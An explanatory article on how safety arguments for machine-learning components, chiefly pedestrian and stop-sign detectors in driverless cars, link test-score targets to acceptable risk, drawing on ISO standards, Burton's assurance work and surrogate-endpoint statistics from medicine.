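# Measurement targets as proxies for acceptable risk in machine-learning safety arguments

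## Safety arguments, acceptable risk and measurement targets

A safety argument for a machine-learning system is a documented line of reasoning for the claim that the system is safe enough to use. Engineers in nuclear power, railways and defence have long written such arguments for other technology, calling them "safety cases" or "assurance arguments". Developers of driverless cars and medical image readers now write them too. Makers of general-purpose AI models do something related when they require stronger safeguards for models that reach a set level of ability, called a capability threshold.

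The top-level claim in a safety argument is about risk, which is how often the system will hurt people and how badly. The supporting evidence is usually about something easier to measure, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector finds in a set of test images. A measurement target is the threshold that the system must meet on such a measure. When the system meets it, developers infer that the risk is acceptable, but this inference can fail at several points.

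Regulators have started to require a full safety argument for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The drafts prescribed no fixed test procedures. Instead, the manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence for an authority or assessor to review, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union likewise supplements its performance tests for fully automated vehicles with documents in which the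 manufacturer demonstrates freedom from unreasonable safety risk, so both regimes require someone to infer risk from results.

### What an assurance argument contains

A self-driving car in a town might have a camera that sends pictures to a neural network, which draws a box around each person it finds. Other software tracks the boxes, predicts where the people will walk and decides whether to brake.

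*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a template for arguing that a component like this detector is safe. The top claim is that the detector satisfies the safety requirements that engineers have allocated to it. This claim holds only in a particular context, so the argument has to state where the camera sits, what the rest of the car does with the boxes, and the operational domain, meaning the roads, weather and speeds the car is meant for. Sub-claims support the top claim by stating that the requirements are the right ones, the training and test data suit them, the trained model meets them, and it continues to meet them once installed in the car. Evidence such as test results, expert reviews or simulation runs supports each sub-claim.

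Many engineers draw these safety arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses it throughout. The notation has separate symbols for claims, assumptions, context, evidence and the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones. A black square on a connecting line marks an assurance claim point, where a separate argument must justify confidence in that step. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a pedestrian emergency braking system, so outsiders can inspect an argument of this type.

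Safety requirements change in kind as engineers translate them into targets for a machine-learning component. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the detector must first identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. "Correct position" is not defined for a neural network's output, so the engineers restate the requirement as a limit on the boxes the network draws. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole person. The engineers then set figures that can be tested. The position must be right to within 5 pixels, and the component must identify anyone present in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, across the expected range of lighting and whatever the person's pose. The 0.93 figure seems far removed from a statement about injuries, though it is only two short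 steps from the requirement about pedestrians at a crossing. All these figures are illustrative and do not describe a real car.

### Risk and the rules for accepting it

Safety engineers use "risk" in a narrow sense. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448 (2022), defines it as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Some engineers multiply the two, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) does. A scrape in a car park every month and a fatal collision every thousand years may then have similar or very different risks, depending on the weight given to a death.

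Measurement cannot determine that weight or how much risk is too much. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves the judgement to society. A risk acceptance criterion turns that judgement into a rule engineers can apply, and most such rules fall into three types.

Some criteria for acceptable risk set a maximum rate of harmful events. Civil aviation has a strict limit, under which catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) quotes this figure from the aerospace guidance. A variant called minimum endogenous mortality starts from the death rate people already face and allows a new technology to add only an insignificant amount.

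Others compare the new system with today's practice. Under the French railway rule GAMAB, a new system must be at least as good overall as the existing one. Few driverless functions have a technical predecessor, so the car industry often compares them with human drivers and asks for a positive risk balance, meaning fewer or milder crashes than people would have caused. The overall balance can be positive even when some people are worse off, for instance if drivers' deaths fall and cyclists' deaths rise. Perhaps for that reason, ISO 21448 also states, in the passage that Putze and colleagues quote, that no known scenario should lead to unreasonable risk for specific road users.

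The last family requires that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), without setting a numerical limit. Developers must keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth.

Comparisons do not require accident statistics. In one of ISO's examples, a lane-keeping assistant tugs at the wheel when it should not. Engineers can set a limit on the strength of the tug by comparing it to a gust of side wind, which drivers have long shown they can handle.

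### Why a limit and ALARP go together

Suppose a team builds the best stop-sign reader that current methods and a sensible budget allow, and it still misses one sign in 200. The reader satisfies ALARP (risk "as low as reasonably practicable") because the team cannot reasonably do more. But a car that relied on this reader alone would regularly drive through stop signs, and only a fixed limit on misses rules it out. Now suppose another team comfortably meets its limit and knows that a cheap batch of night-time pictures would halve the remaining misses. The limit gives that team no reason to collect them, but ALARP does. ALARP also becomes stricter as methods improve, which suits a field where any official list of good techniques soon goes out of date.

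The two criteria require different evidence. Showing that a model meets the limit requires a final test on enough examples that represent the intended use and that developers did not use in any way while building the model. If the limit is one miss in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss support it at 95% confidence, and careful training does not reduce the number needed.

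The evidence for ALARP is a record of the team's effort: which designs, data and checks it tried, what each gained and cost, and why the team stopped where it did. Scores from trial runs during development belong in this record. Because the team used those scores to choose the model, they overstate its performance, and offering them as proof that the model meets the limit confuses the two criteria. The reverse confusion is probably more common. A long list of good practices, each carried out properly, shows only that the team tried hard, but it can be mistaken for proof that the failure rate is low.

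### Acceptance criteria and validation targets in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with harm that systems can cause without any fault. ISO gives the example of an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and stops hard on a motorway. The electronics and software work as designed, but the system's perception is not good enough for the situation. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

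The standard distinguishes acceptance criteria from validation targets. An acceptance criterion represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", for instance one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", for instance no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a set number of hours. *Contributing Factors* explains that the criterion helps to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the target sets how many hours or representative miles of testing are needed to show that it is.

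*Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) says that current criteria rely heavily on databases of fatal accidents and studies of ordinary driving.

An annex to the standard shows how to get from one to the other, and Putze and colleagues take the example apart. It begins with a tolerable rate of some harm, A, and factorises it:

A = R × P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity)

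R is the rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are the chance that the behaviour occurs where it can hurt someone, the chance that nobody then averts the accident, and the chance that the accident is as severe as the harm in question. Engineers solve for R and work out how long a test must run without the behaviour occurring. If the behaviour occurs at random at rate R, the chance that it doesn't occur in T hours is e^(−RT). Setting that chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives T ≈ 3/R.

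An example with invented numbers shows how the factors reduce the testing needed. Suppose the hazardous behaviour is needless hard braking, and the tolerable rate of serious injury is one in 100 million hours. Suppose also that another car is following closely one time in ten, its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in ten, and one collision in ten seriously injures someone. The car may then brake needlessly once in 100,000 hours, and 300,000 hours of testing without needless hard braking would support that rate. Testing the injury rate directly would take 300 million hours without a serious injury.

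The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats these as known from field data, although they depend on the car under test. A system that drives mostly on motorways, or that works only behind another vehicle, will meet more trucks than the average driver does. If the true exposure in the braking example were three in ten, the same 300,000 hours would support a limit only a third as strict. The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, whereas most injuries can come about in several ways. Putze and colleagues therefore propose summing over every known combination of triggering condition, behaviour and hazardous event, with each probability validated for the system or its omission justified. They also point out that the binding clauses of the standard do not require anyone to quantify risk.

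There are fewer terms for targets below the level of the whole car. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes splitting a global criterion into validation targets for each class of scenario, to be checked in simulation, on a track or on the road. Patel and Jung (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" for parts such as a sensor or a detector but does not define it. Most machine-learning scores enter a safety argument at the level of these parts.

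### Why machine learning widens the gap

Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but no one can write a full specification of what a pedestrian looks like. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend a component to do and the explicit requirements developers use to build and test it. In practice the training examples fill this gap, and the National Academies say that training data specify a machine-learning component. This works for ordinary cases, which are plentiful in the data, but it works badly for rare ones such as accidents.

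A model's errors also depend on features of the input that nobody thought to list. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure with very high reported accuracy, although 93.6% of the patients in its training data were men. Its overall score could not show how well it would work in a hospital with as many women as men. A detector's score is likewise an average over a particular mix of distances, weather and streets. The same model can fail at a different rate on a different mix.

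Patel and Jung tested this on detectors that find cars in laser-scanner data. They set a limit on the average share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, chose a cut-off for rejecting uncertain detections in one condition, and applied the same cut-off in another. When they counted each frame as separate evidence, some cut-offs that had met the limit exceeded it at long distance or in rain. Counting by recording is sounder, because successive frames of one recording resemble each other. By that count, neither of the two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, had enough recordings to show that any of the limits was met or that any transfer had failed. The frame-level failures therefore suggest a problem but don't establish one. The shortage of independent recordings is the firmer result, and it affects anyone who cites a score from these datasets as evidence about performance in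 rain.

### Scores in place of risk

Hawkins and colleagues give the basic reason for using proxies, quantities measured in place of the one that matters. A model offers no direct reading of risk or safety. Developers can measure only features of the model, so they must translate a safety requirement into something like a count of correct answers on a test set. Four terms recur in these translations:

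- A false negative is a miss: a pedestrian is there and the detector does not report one.
- Recall is the share of the real pedestrians that the detector finds.
- Precision is the share of the detector's reports that correspond to real pedestrians.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing well on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, such as flooded roads or a failing sensor.

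If a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians and the detector makes 980 detections, of which 930 are correct, its recall is 0.93, its precision is about 0.95, and it misses 70 pedestrians (false negatives). These figures do not show whether those 70 were standing on a distant pavement or stepping off the kerb.

The AMLAS guidance gives the example of a model that misreads a 40 mph speed sign. Accuracy counts a reading of 30 mph and a reading of 70 mph as equal errors, but the second is far more likely to kill someone. Weighting errors by their consequences helps, but the weights depend on things outside the model, such as the road, the traffic, and whether a stored map would overrule the camera before the car sped up. An error becomes a hazardous failure only if the rest of the system does not catch it. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that relying heavily on one measure tends to produce systems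 that meet their acceptance criteria and still behave in ways nobody intended.

### From acceptable harm to harm in use

Paterson and colleagues work through the full sequence of steps for a component that detects stop signs. Each step depends on the one before, so a safety argument based on a test score depends on all of them.

1. Acceptable harm. Society, or a regulator on its behalf, decides how many collisions at junctions it will tolerate, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
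2. System requirement. Engineers convert this into a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving, which requires an estimate of how many signs the car will meet.
3. Component requirement. The detector sees each sign in many frames, so it must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It may report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, 1% would mean a phantom sign every three or four seconds, so the figure makes sense only if later software filters out brief false reports.
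4. Measured property. The developers choose mean average precision, a single number that combines recall, precision and how well the predicted boxes overlap the true ones. It measures overlap in the picture and not metres on the road, so they must also show that the one tracks the other.
5. Test score. The model must reach at least 0.90, and must hold that level across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign.
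6. Harm in use. The car drives on real roads, and some number of collisions follows. A score of 0.90 supports a claim about that number only if each earlier conversion was sound and the roads resemble the test, which is what a claim of "demonstrable correlation" between score and risk would have to establish.

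## From a met target to a claim of acceptable risk

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) expresses the step from a test score to a safety claim as a formula and lists what would justify that step. The list includes a "demonstrable correlation" between the measurement target and the performance that safety requires. The paper, by researchers at Bosch and the University of York, was written with camera-based driving functions in mind, but the formula is not specific to cars.

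### A contract for the model

The ideal claim about a piece of software is that it gives the specified output for every input. Nobody can write that specification for pedestrians, so Burton and colleagues use a safety contract, which covers only what safety depends on. If an input i satisfies the stated assumptions A, the output M(i) of the trained model must satisfy the stated guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)), for every input i

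For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might be that the lens is clean and the person is within 50 metres. The guarantee might be that the detector draws a box within a few pixels of the person's true position. A single picture that satisfies the assumptions but violates the guarantee shows that the detector does not meet the contract, so testers can search for such pictures.

That search would find a failure in any real detector. Burton and colleagues therefore require only that, across the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the guarantees hold with a probability above a set level, called the contract performance. Like a test score, this probability depends on the mix of pictures. An ordinary trained network always gives the same answer for the same picture, so "99.9% of the time" is meaningful only for a given stream of pictures, which the 2019 formula does not specify.

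### The formula

Developers test the model on a sample s of inputs and turn the results into a number, E(s). The inference is then:

E(s) > MeasurementTarget ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

- I is the set of all inputs the model could receive, i is any one of them, and s is a sample from I. Both i and the sample must satisfy the assumptions A.
- E is the evidence function. In the simplest case E(s) is the share of tests that the model passes.
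- MeasurementTarget is the score that the developers have decided the model must exceed.
- G(i, M(i)) is the statement that the model's output for i satisfies the guarantees, and ρ is the probability that this statement is true.
- ContractPerformance is the level that this probability must exceed.
- The arrow ⇒ means "implies".

The two thresholds differ even when the test measures the guaranteed performance directly. Suppose the contract performance is 0.999 and the developers have 5,000 independent pictures that represent the intended use. A detector with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would average five failures, but about 4% of the time it would fail on one picture or none. For 95% confidence, the target therefore has to be at least 4,999 passes out of 5,000, or 0.9998.

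We can derive that target from sampling theory because the score and the contract performance count the same event. Sampling theory doesn't help if E measures something else, such as how much noise can be added to a picture before the detector stops detecting the person. Someone then has to show that detectors that tolerate more noise also violate the contract less often.

Burton and colleagues extend the formula to several pieces of evidence, each with its own sample and target:

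E₁(s₁) > MeasurementTarget₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₙ(sₙ) > MeasurementTargetₙ ⇒ ρ(G(i, M(i))) > ContractPerformance

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the conclusion follows only if the model exceeds every target. This form suits real safety arguments, which combine test scores, simulations and analyses of the network. But extra conditions strengthen the argument only if they can fail separately. For example, if recall, precision and average box overlap are all computed on the same sunny pictures, meeting all three targets doesn't show how the model performs in rain.

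### Links above and below the contract

The safety argument has to show both that a model with the contract performance makes the car safe enough and that the test score establishes that performance. Either claim can fail while the other holds. A detector may truly satisfy its contract 99.9% of the time in a car that meets 2,000 pedestrians a day. It would then miss two people a day, which is tolerable only if the rest of the car catches nearly all of those misses. Another detector may have a strict enough contract but a test score that comes entirely from daylight pictures, which doesn't establish that it meets the contract at night.

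Burton and colleagues mark six assurance claim points in their template:

| Claim point | What the separate argument must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | The assumptions about the operating conditions and the rest of the system are valid |
| 2 | The performance required by the contract is enough for the safety of the whole system |
| 3 | The training process and choice of model lead to a function that meets its requirements |
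| 4 | The training data are sufficient for that |
| 5 | The test data are sufficient to support the performance claim |
| 6 | The evidence generated from the test data is sufficient to support it |

Claim point 2 links the contract to system safety, and Burton and colleagues leave it to engineers who know the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, requires a version of this link, in which developers justify that the refined requirements on the AI system are reasonable for achieving the safety requirements passed down to it from the vehicle. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) also uses the stop-sign detector that has to find a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. It lists the considerations behind these figures, including the camera's frame rate, the number of detections the decision software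 needs, the car's top speed and its worst-case braking. It does not show how 95% is calculated from them, so a reader cannot check whether 94% would have been unsafe.

Claim points 5 and 6 together form the link from the test up to the contract. Burton and colleagues list four claims that would strengthen them, two about the test data and two about the measurement:

- The sample can reveal faults in the model that would violate the performance requirements.
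- The sample represents the input domain, so the score on it indicates the score over the whole domain.
- There is a demonstrable correlation between the measurement target and the contract performance.
- The results extend to the whole input domain, even where the root causes of errors are unknown.

The two claims about the sample can conflict. A sample that represents ordinary driving contains very little fog, but exposing fog-related faults takes far more fog than drivers meet. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, give an example from a detector tested on 10,000 varied street pictures. Over all conditions, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 0.65. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. If it had found all 22, the overall recall would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so no realistic target for the overall score could have exposed the problem.

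Twenty-two people are too few for a good estimate of recall in fog, and some of them may have been in the same picture. Herd and colleagues address this by giving the contract a separate guarantee for each combination of weather and light. The guarantee for fog then has its own wide margin of uncertainty, which engineers can use to decide where to collect more pictures or restrict the car's use. This does not supply the missing data, and it works only if someone thought to make fog a category.

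### A detector with the lower half of each person covered

For their case study, Burton and colleagues chose the requirement that a detector find pedestrians even when something partly hides them, such as a baby stroller or street furniture. The usual test would include some partly hidden pedestrians and count how many the detector finds. Burton and colleagues wanted to know whether such a test could reveal why a detector fails.

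They trained SqueezeNet, a compact image-recognition network, on CityPersons, a public dataset of street pictures with boxes around the pedestrians. They then examined its feature maps, grids of numbers that show where in a picture a learned filter responds. After finding maps that seemed to respond to people's lower bodies, they covered the lower half of every person the detector had found in the dataset's 383 Munich pictures. They counted a map as active if its average value was higher over the lower half of the person's box than over the whole picture.

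For the ten entries Burton and colleagues report, the maps were active in about 80% to 85% of cases when the lower body was visible and in 5% to 25% when it was covered. They conclude that the network has learned features tied to particular body parts, which a count of false positives and false negatives would not reveal.

A test set might contain plenty of "partly hidden people", most of them carrying bags in front of their chests. A detector that relies heavily on legs could pass this test and then miss people whose legs are hidden behind parked cars. If engineers know that the detector relies on legs, they can split the test set by hidden body part and set a target for each.

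The experiment is weaker as evidence that this detector has such a fault. It used maps selected because they responded to lower bodies, which partly explains the high figures for uncovered people. Covering any patch of a picture also removes edges and textures that filters respond to, and the study has no comparison with the upper half covered. Two pairs of entries have identical percentages for uncovered people, probably because they record the same map at successive stages of the network, so there may be fewer than ten separate findings.

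The sample also consists of the detector's own detections, so it leaves out the people the detector missed and, as an example picture shows, includes a road sign mistaken for a person. Most importantly, Burton and colleagues do not report how many more people the detector missed once their legs were covered. They connect a visible body part to activity inside the network, but they do not connect that activity to misses, or any test score to contract performance. Testing the correlation they ask for would require at least paired values of the score and contract performance.

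### How two common kinds of evidence fare

Burton and colleagues also judge, by reasoning rather than experiment, how well two kinds of evidence support their four claims. Test-set scores support the relevance claim well, because a failure on a realistic picture directly shows a weakness in the model. They support the other claims less well, because the test pictures probably share the biases of the training pictures, rare dangerous cases may be missing, and the size of the set limits how demanding a target it can support.

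The other kind is a mathematical check of robustness. It takes one picture and exhaustively searches a defined region of slightly altered versions for any that make the network give a wrong answer. If the search finds none, the region contains none, a guarantee that ordinary testing cannot give. But the result covers only the pictures and the size of alteration chosen. Burton and colleagues call the correlation between the parameters of this analysis and the contract performance "unclear", and they found no clear method for extending the results to the whole input domain.

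A proof can therefore be less useful to a safety argument than a rough pass rate, because the pass rate gives partial evidence about the risk to pedestrians, while the proven property's effect on that risk is unknown. Burton and colleagues conclude that existing evaluation methods provide evidence of "only limited value" for a safety case and look to combinations of methods for stronger evidence.

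### Burton's causal model

In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) tries to specify which combination would be enough. Burton first makes the vague probability in the 2019 formula precise by weighting each input by its chance of occurring in the operational domain. A model is acceptably safe if, among inputs that satisfy the assumptions, the weighted share that also satisfies the guarantees is at least the acceptance criterion, AC.

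AC is easy to misread because an acceptance criterion in ISO 21448 can be an accident rate for the vehicle, while in Burton's formula it is the minimum tolerable probability that the model fulfils its guarantees. AC in the formula has the same role as the 2019 contract performance, so a separate argument is still needed to link a model that reaches AC to vehicle safety.

Nobody knows the true weights for city traffic. Developers can only estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures in a sample by the sample's size, which treats every sampled input as equally likely. Burton describes even this measured rate, λ, as a proxy. This point is stronger than the usual complaint about benchmark scores because it applies to developers who test exactly the right guarantee.

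The causal model describes how a harmful failure comes about. For example, suppose a detector's training pictures include few wheelchair users. This gap in the data is the root cause. It leaves the detector with an insufficiency, perhaps a reliance on walking legs. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition occurs, in this case a wheelchair user crossing the road. The detector then makes an error, which software further along, such as a comparison with radar, may correct. If it does not, the error becomes a safety-related failure.

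Burton sorts evidence into four categories by the part of this chain it bears on. The first is direct measurement of the whole machine-learning system's failure rate, which Burton expects to be insufficient alone in most cases. A lower tolerable rate requires a more precise estimate, and failures cluster in ways that make a modest sample misleading.

A second body of evidence concerns insufficiencies inside the model: how its errors are distributed, which conditions trigger them, how robust it is to small changes, and what can be learned from its internal workings. A single average is not enough because it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 metres before a stop sign in just under six seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames a second. One detector might miss a scattered 5% of frames at every sign, while another might detect 19 signs in every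 frame and miss the twentieth entirely. Both meet a requirement of 95% of frames, but the software that processes the detections can easily fill in scattered misses, whereas it can't recover a sign that was never detected.

The third category is operation-time measures, such as plausibility checks, alarms for unfamiliar inputs and comparisons with other sensors. The evidence for them is the share of each class of error that they catch. Suppose a camera-based detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar check recovers 90% of those misses. The remaining rate is 0.2%, provided the 90% figure applies to the people this camera tends to miss. The figure does not apply if both sensors often miss small children.

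The last category covers design-time measures that reduce insufficiencies, such as better training data, a different type of network or a narrower operational domain. Developers judge their effect by revisiting the failure measurements and the analyses of the model. Burton expects this to take several rounds, and accepts that for many applications a convincing argument will be possible only by restricting what the system does.

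### The "leap of faith"

The 2022 version of the inference looks much like the 2019 formula for several pieces of evidence, with validation targets (VT) in place of measurement targets:

E₁ ≥ VT₁ ∧ … ∧ Eₙ ≥ VTₙ ⇒ind 1 − λ ≥ AC

The important change is the small "ind", for "inductive". It means that meeting the targets makes the conclusion more credible, but the model may still be unsafe. If the implication were an ordinary one, a true premise with a false conclusion would refute the formula. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith" and describes the task of safety assurance as finding evidence to make it as small as possible.

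Burton also changes what the evidence has to correlate with. In 2019 the measurement target had to correlate with contract performance, whereas in 2022 Burton requires a "clear correlation" between the properties under investigation, the effectiveness of the methods that measure them, and the "residual safety-relevant failures", which are the failures that the other software does not correct.

A score could pass the 2019 test and fail this one. Suppose a score counts false alarms and misses equally, and a filter removes nearly all false alarms before the car reacts. Developers could then raise the score a lot by reducing false alarms, with almost no effect on the failures that remain after filtering. Burton similarly argues, about standard summary measures built from precision and recall, that a model with fewer misses and more scattered false alarms may be preferable because misses are often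 harder to catch and more dangerous.

Burton provides no data on any such correlation. The paper's pedestrian example matches types of error with likely causes, countermeasures and metrics, but leaves the permitted error rates and the number of consecutive pictures to be set for each application. Burton also asks researchers who propose a safety method to show that it evaluates the intended property and that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. The second is much harder to show because it requires observing failures of the whole system, which are rare in a good system.

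### The assurance gap

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, separate the guarantees G from the observable properties P that developers measure in their place. A guarantee might be that the model locates hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres. If developers cannot check this directly, they check properties such as precision, recall or robustness, which they only hypothesise to be related to it. The assumption behind the whole approach is then an approximate equality:

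(samples where A and P hold) ÷ (samples where A holds) ≈ Pr(G holds in operation, given A)

The left side is a count from a test, and the right side is a probability on the road, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Burton and Herd use "assurance gap" for the lack of knowledge about the difference between the estimated and actual failure rates. Engineers usually don't know the size of this difference, and sometimes don't even know its direction. If they knew it precisely, they could tighten the target to allow for it, even if it were large.

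The equality involves two substitutions, which an invented example can separate. Suppose a detector's boxes overlap the true ones enough in 97% of test pictures, which is property P. In the same pictures, the position is right to within 20 centimetres in only 94%, because a small error in the box means a large error on the ground for distant people. On the road the figure is 91%, because distant people are more common there than in the test set. Half of the six-point difference comes from measuring overlap instead of position, and half from the choice of pictures. A larger and more varied test set would reduce only the second half, so developers who never measure position could still overestimate the model's safety however many pictures they add.

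In their analysis of a pedestrian detector, Burton and Herd identify a weakness in the inference itself, which is that the chosen properties may not reflect the insufficiencies that lead to violations of the safety requirements. A wrong choice may become apparent only during testing or use. They recommend analysing the causes of observed failures and revising the properties accordingly. They also treat direct tests of the safety requirements as essential, even where such tests cannot cover every input, partly to check that models with the desired properties fulfil the requirements. This check is the paper's most practical suggestion, because it gives developers a reason to measure P and G on the same pictures whenever they can.

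Both sides of the approximate equality apply only while the assumptions hold. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, add the other case. In ordinary probabilities, their argument rests on the following sum:

Pr(G) = Pr(A) × Pr(G given A) + Pr(not A) × Pr(G given not A)

Suppose a contract's assumptions hold 99% of the time, and its guarantees hold with probability 0.999 when they do. If the guarantees hold only half the time when the assumptions fail, the overall probability is about 0.994. The failure rate is then about six times the rate under the contract's assumptions, and most failures occur in the 1% of the time that the contract does not cover. Herd and colleagues therefore require a separate claim of resilience. In their example, a motorway pilot that reads construction signs must detect when its camera is outside its normal working range and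 switch itself off.

In the same example, the claim also goes slightly beyond the evidence. The claim is that the model classifies each construction sign correctly when the assumptions hold, but the evidence is a recall of 0.98. Herd and colleagues use this figure to show how to calculate confidence in an argument, and do not derive it from the number of signs that a motorway pilot could safely miss.

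Standards have since adopted parts of this scheme. Burton proposed in 2022 that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, refer to a causal model of safety and to conditions for effective arguments. The published version, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), has sections on cause-and-effect chains, categories of evidence, the role of quantitative targets, and the design of metrics and thresholds. Covering these topics does not by itself provide target values. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) wrote that it was often unclear how the available metrics relate to safety requirements, how to select suitable target values, and how much confidence the results justify.

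## What evidence of correlation would have to show

Burton and colleagues ask for a "demonstrable correlation" between the measurement target and the contract performance. Engineers fix both thresholds in advance, so the two cannot literally correlate, although a model's score and its rate of failures in use can. Burton later called for researchers to investigate such correlations empirically but did not specify what result would be good enough.

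Medical statisticians have worked on a very similar problem since the 1980s. Survival takes years to measure, so drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The statisticians' methods for checking a surrogate apply to test scores with few changes.

### Models, versions or situations

Showing a correlation requires several cases that differ. One detector with one recall figure and one failure rate gives a single point on a graph, and a line of any slope can pass through it. Developers can get more points in three ways, and each supports a different decision.

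Comparing detectors from twenty suppliers would help a carmaker choose a supplier. Comparing successive versions of one detector would show whether a better score after retraining usually comes with fewer hazardous failures, which the team needs to know before it releases the next version. Comparing one detector's results on different streets would show whether it fails more often where its score is low. That would help the team decide where the car should not drive, but would be of little help in judging the next version.

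*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) draws a similar distinction for products built on large language models. Product teams usually check that an automatic grader agrees with people about individual answers, or that a benchmark ranks models as people would. Neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will also improve outcomes for users. Showing that requires measuring the correlation across past changes to the product, using each change's effect on the score and its effect on users.

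### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), drugs that suppressed a surrogate for the risk of death more than doubled the death rate. The surrogate was extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. Heart attack patients who have these beats are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the beats seemed likely to prevent deaths. The trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

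*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a surrogate can correlate perfectly with the true outcome among the patients in each arm of a trial and still give the wrong direction for the treatment's effect on that outcome. This can happen when the line relating the two is steeper in one arm. In the paper's example, fewer men on finasteride developed prostate cancer, but a larger fraction of their cancers were high-grade, so the fall in cancers did not establish that fewer men would die.

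A new version of a detector can miss fewer pedestrians but have more hazardous misses, even if total and hazardous misses are perfectly correlated within each version. For example, version A might miss 100 pedestrians in a test, 10 of them in the car's path, while version B misses 60, 15 of them in the car's path. B has the better score but 50% more hazardous misses. The correlation across streets could still be perfect for both versions, if hazardous misses were exactly one in ten of all misses on every street for A and one in four for B.

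Ross Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a condition that rules this out. Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, set out the four criteria that follow from Prentice's definition:

- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the true endpoint.
- The surrogate is related to the true endpoint.
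- The surrogate captures the treatment's full effect on the true endpoint.

For a detector, the last criterion means that once we know the number of misses, it makes no difference which version produced them. Versions A and B don't meet this criterion, because a miss by B is two and a half times as likely to be hazardous as a miss by A.

The last criterion is hard to use. Researchers usually check it by adjusting for the surrogate and testing whether any effect of the treatment remains. A small study can easily find no significant effect because it has too little data, so surrogates pass more easily in weaker studies. Molenberghs and colleagues construct a case in which the surrogate allows exact prediction of the true endpoint but fails the criterion. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the Prentice criteria conceptually important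 but of limited use in practice.

Molenberghs and colleagues recommend using data from many trials, which let researchers measure two kinds of association separately. Individual-level association is the correlation between the surrogate and the true endpoint across patients, after adjusting for treatment and trial. Trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true endpoint across trials. Each is expressed as an R², the share of variation in one quantity that the other explains. A single trial gives only one pair of effects, so it cannot show trial-level association, just as one model with one score cannot show a correlation.

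Schultzberg proves with two counterexamples that neither kind of association implies the other. In the first, every product change raises the score and affects the outcome only through the score, as Prentice required. But a higher score improves the outcome for half of the changes and worsens it for the other half, so the size of the gain in score does not predict whether users benefit. In the second, the effect on the score always equals the effect on the outcome, although Prentice's condition fails for every change.

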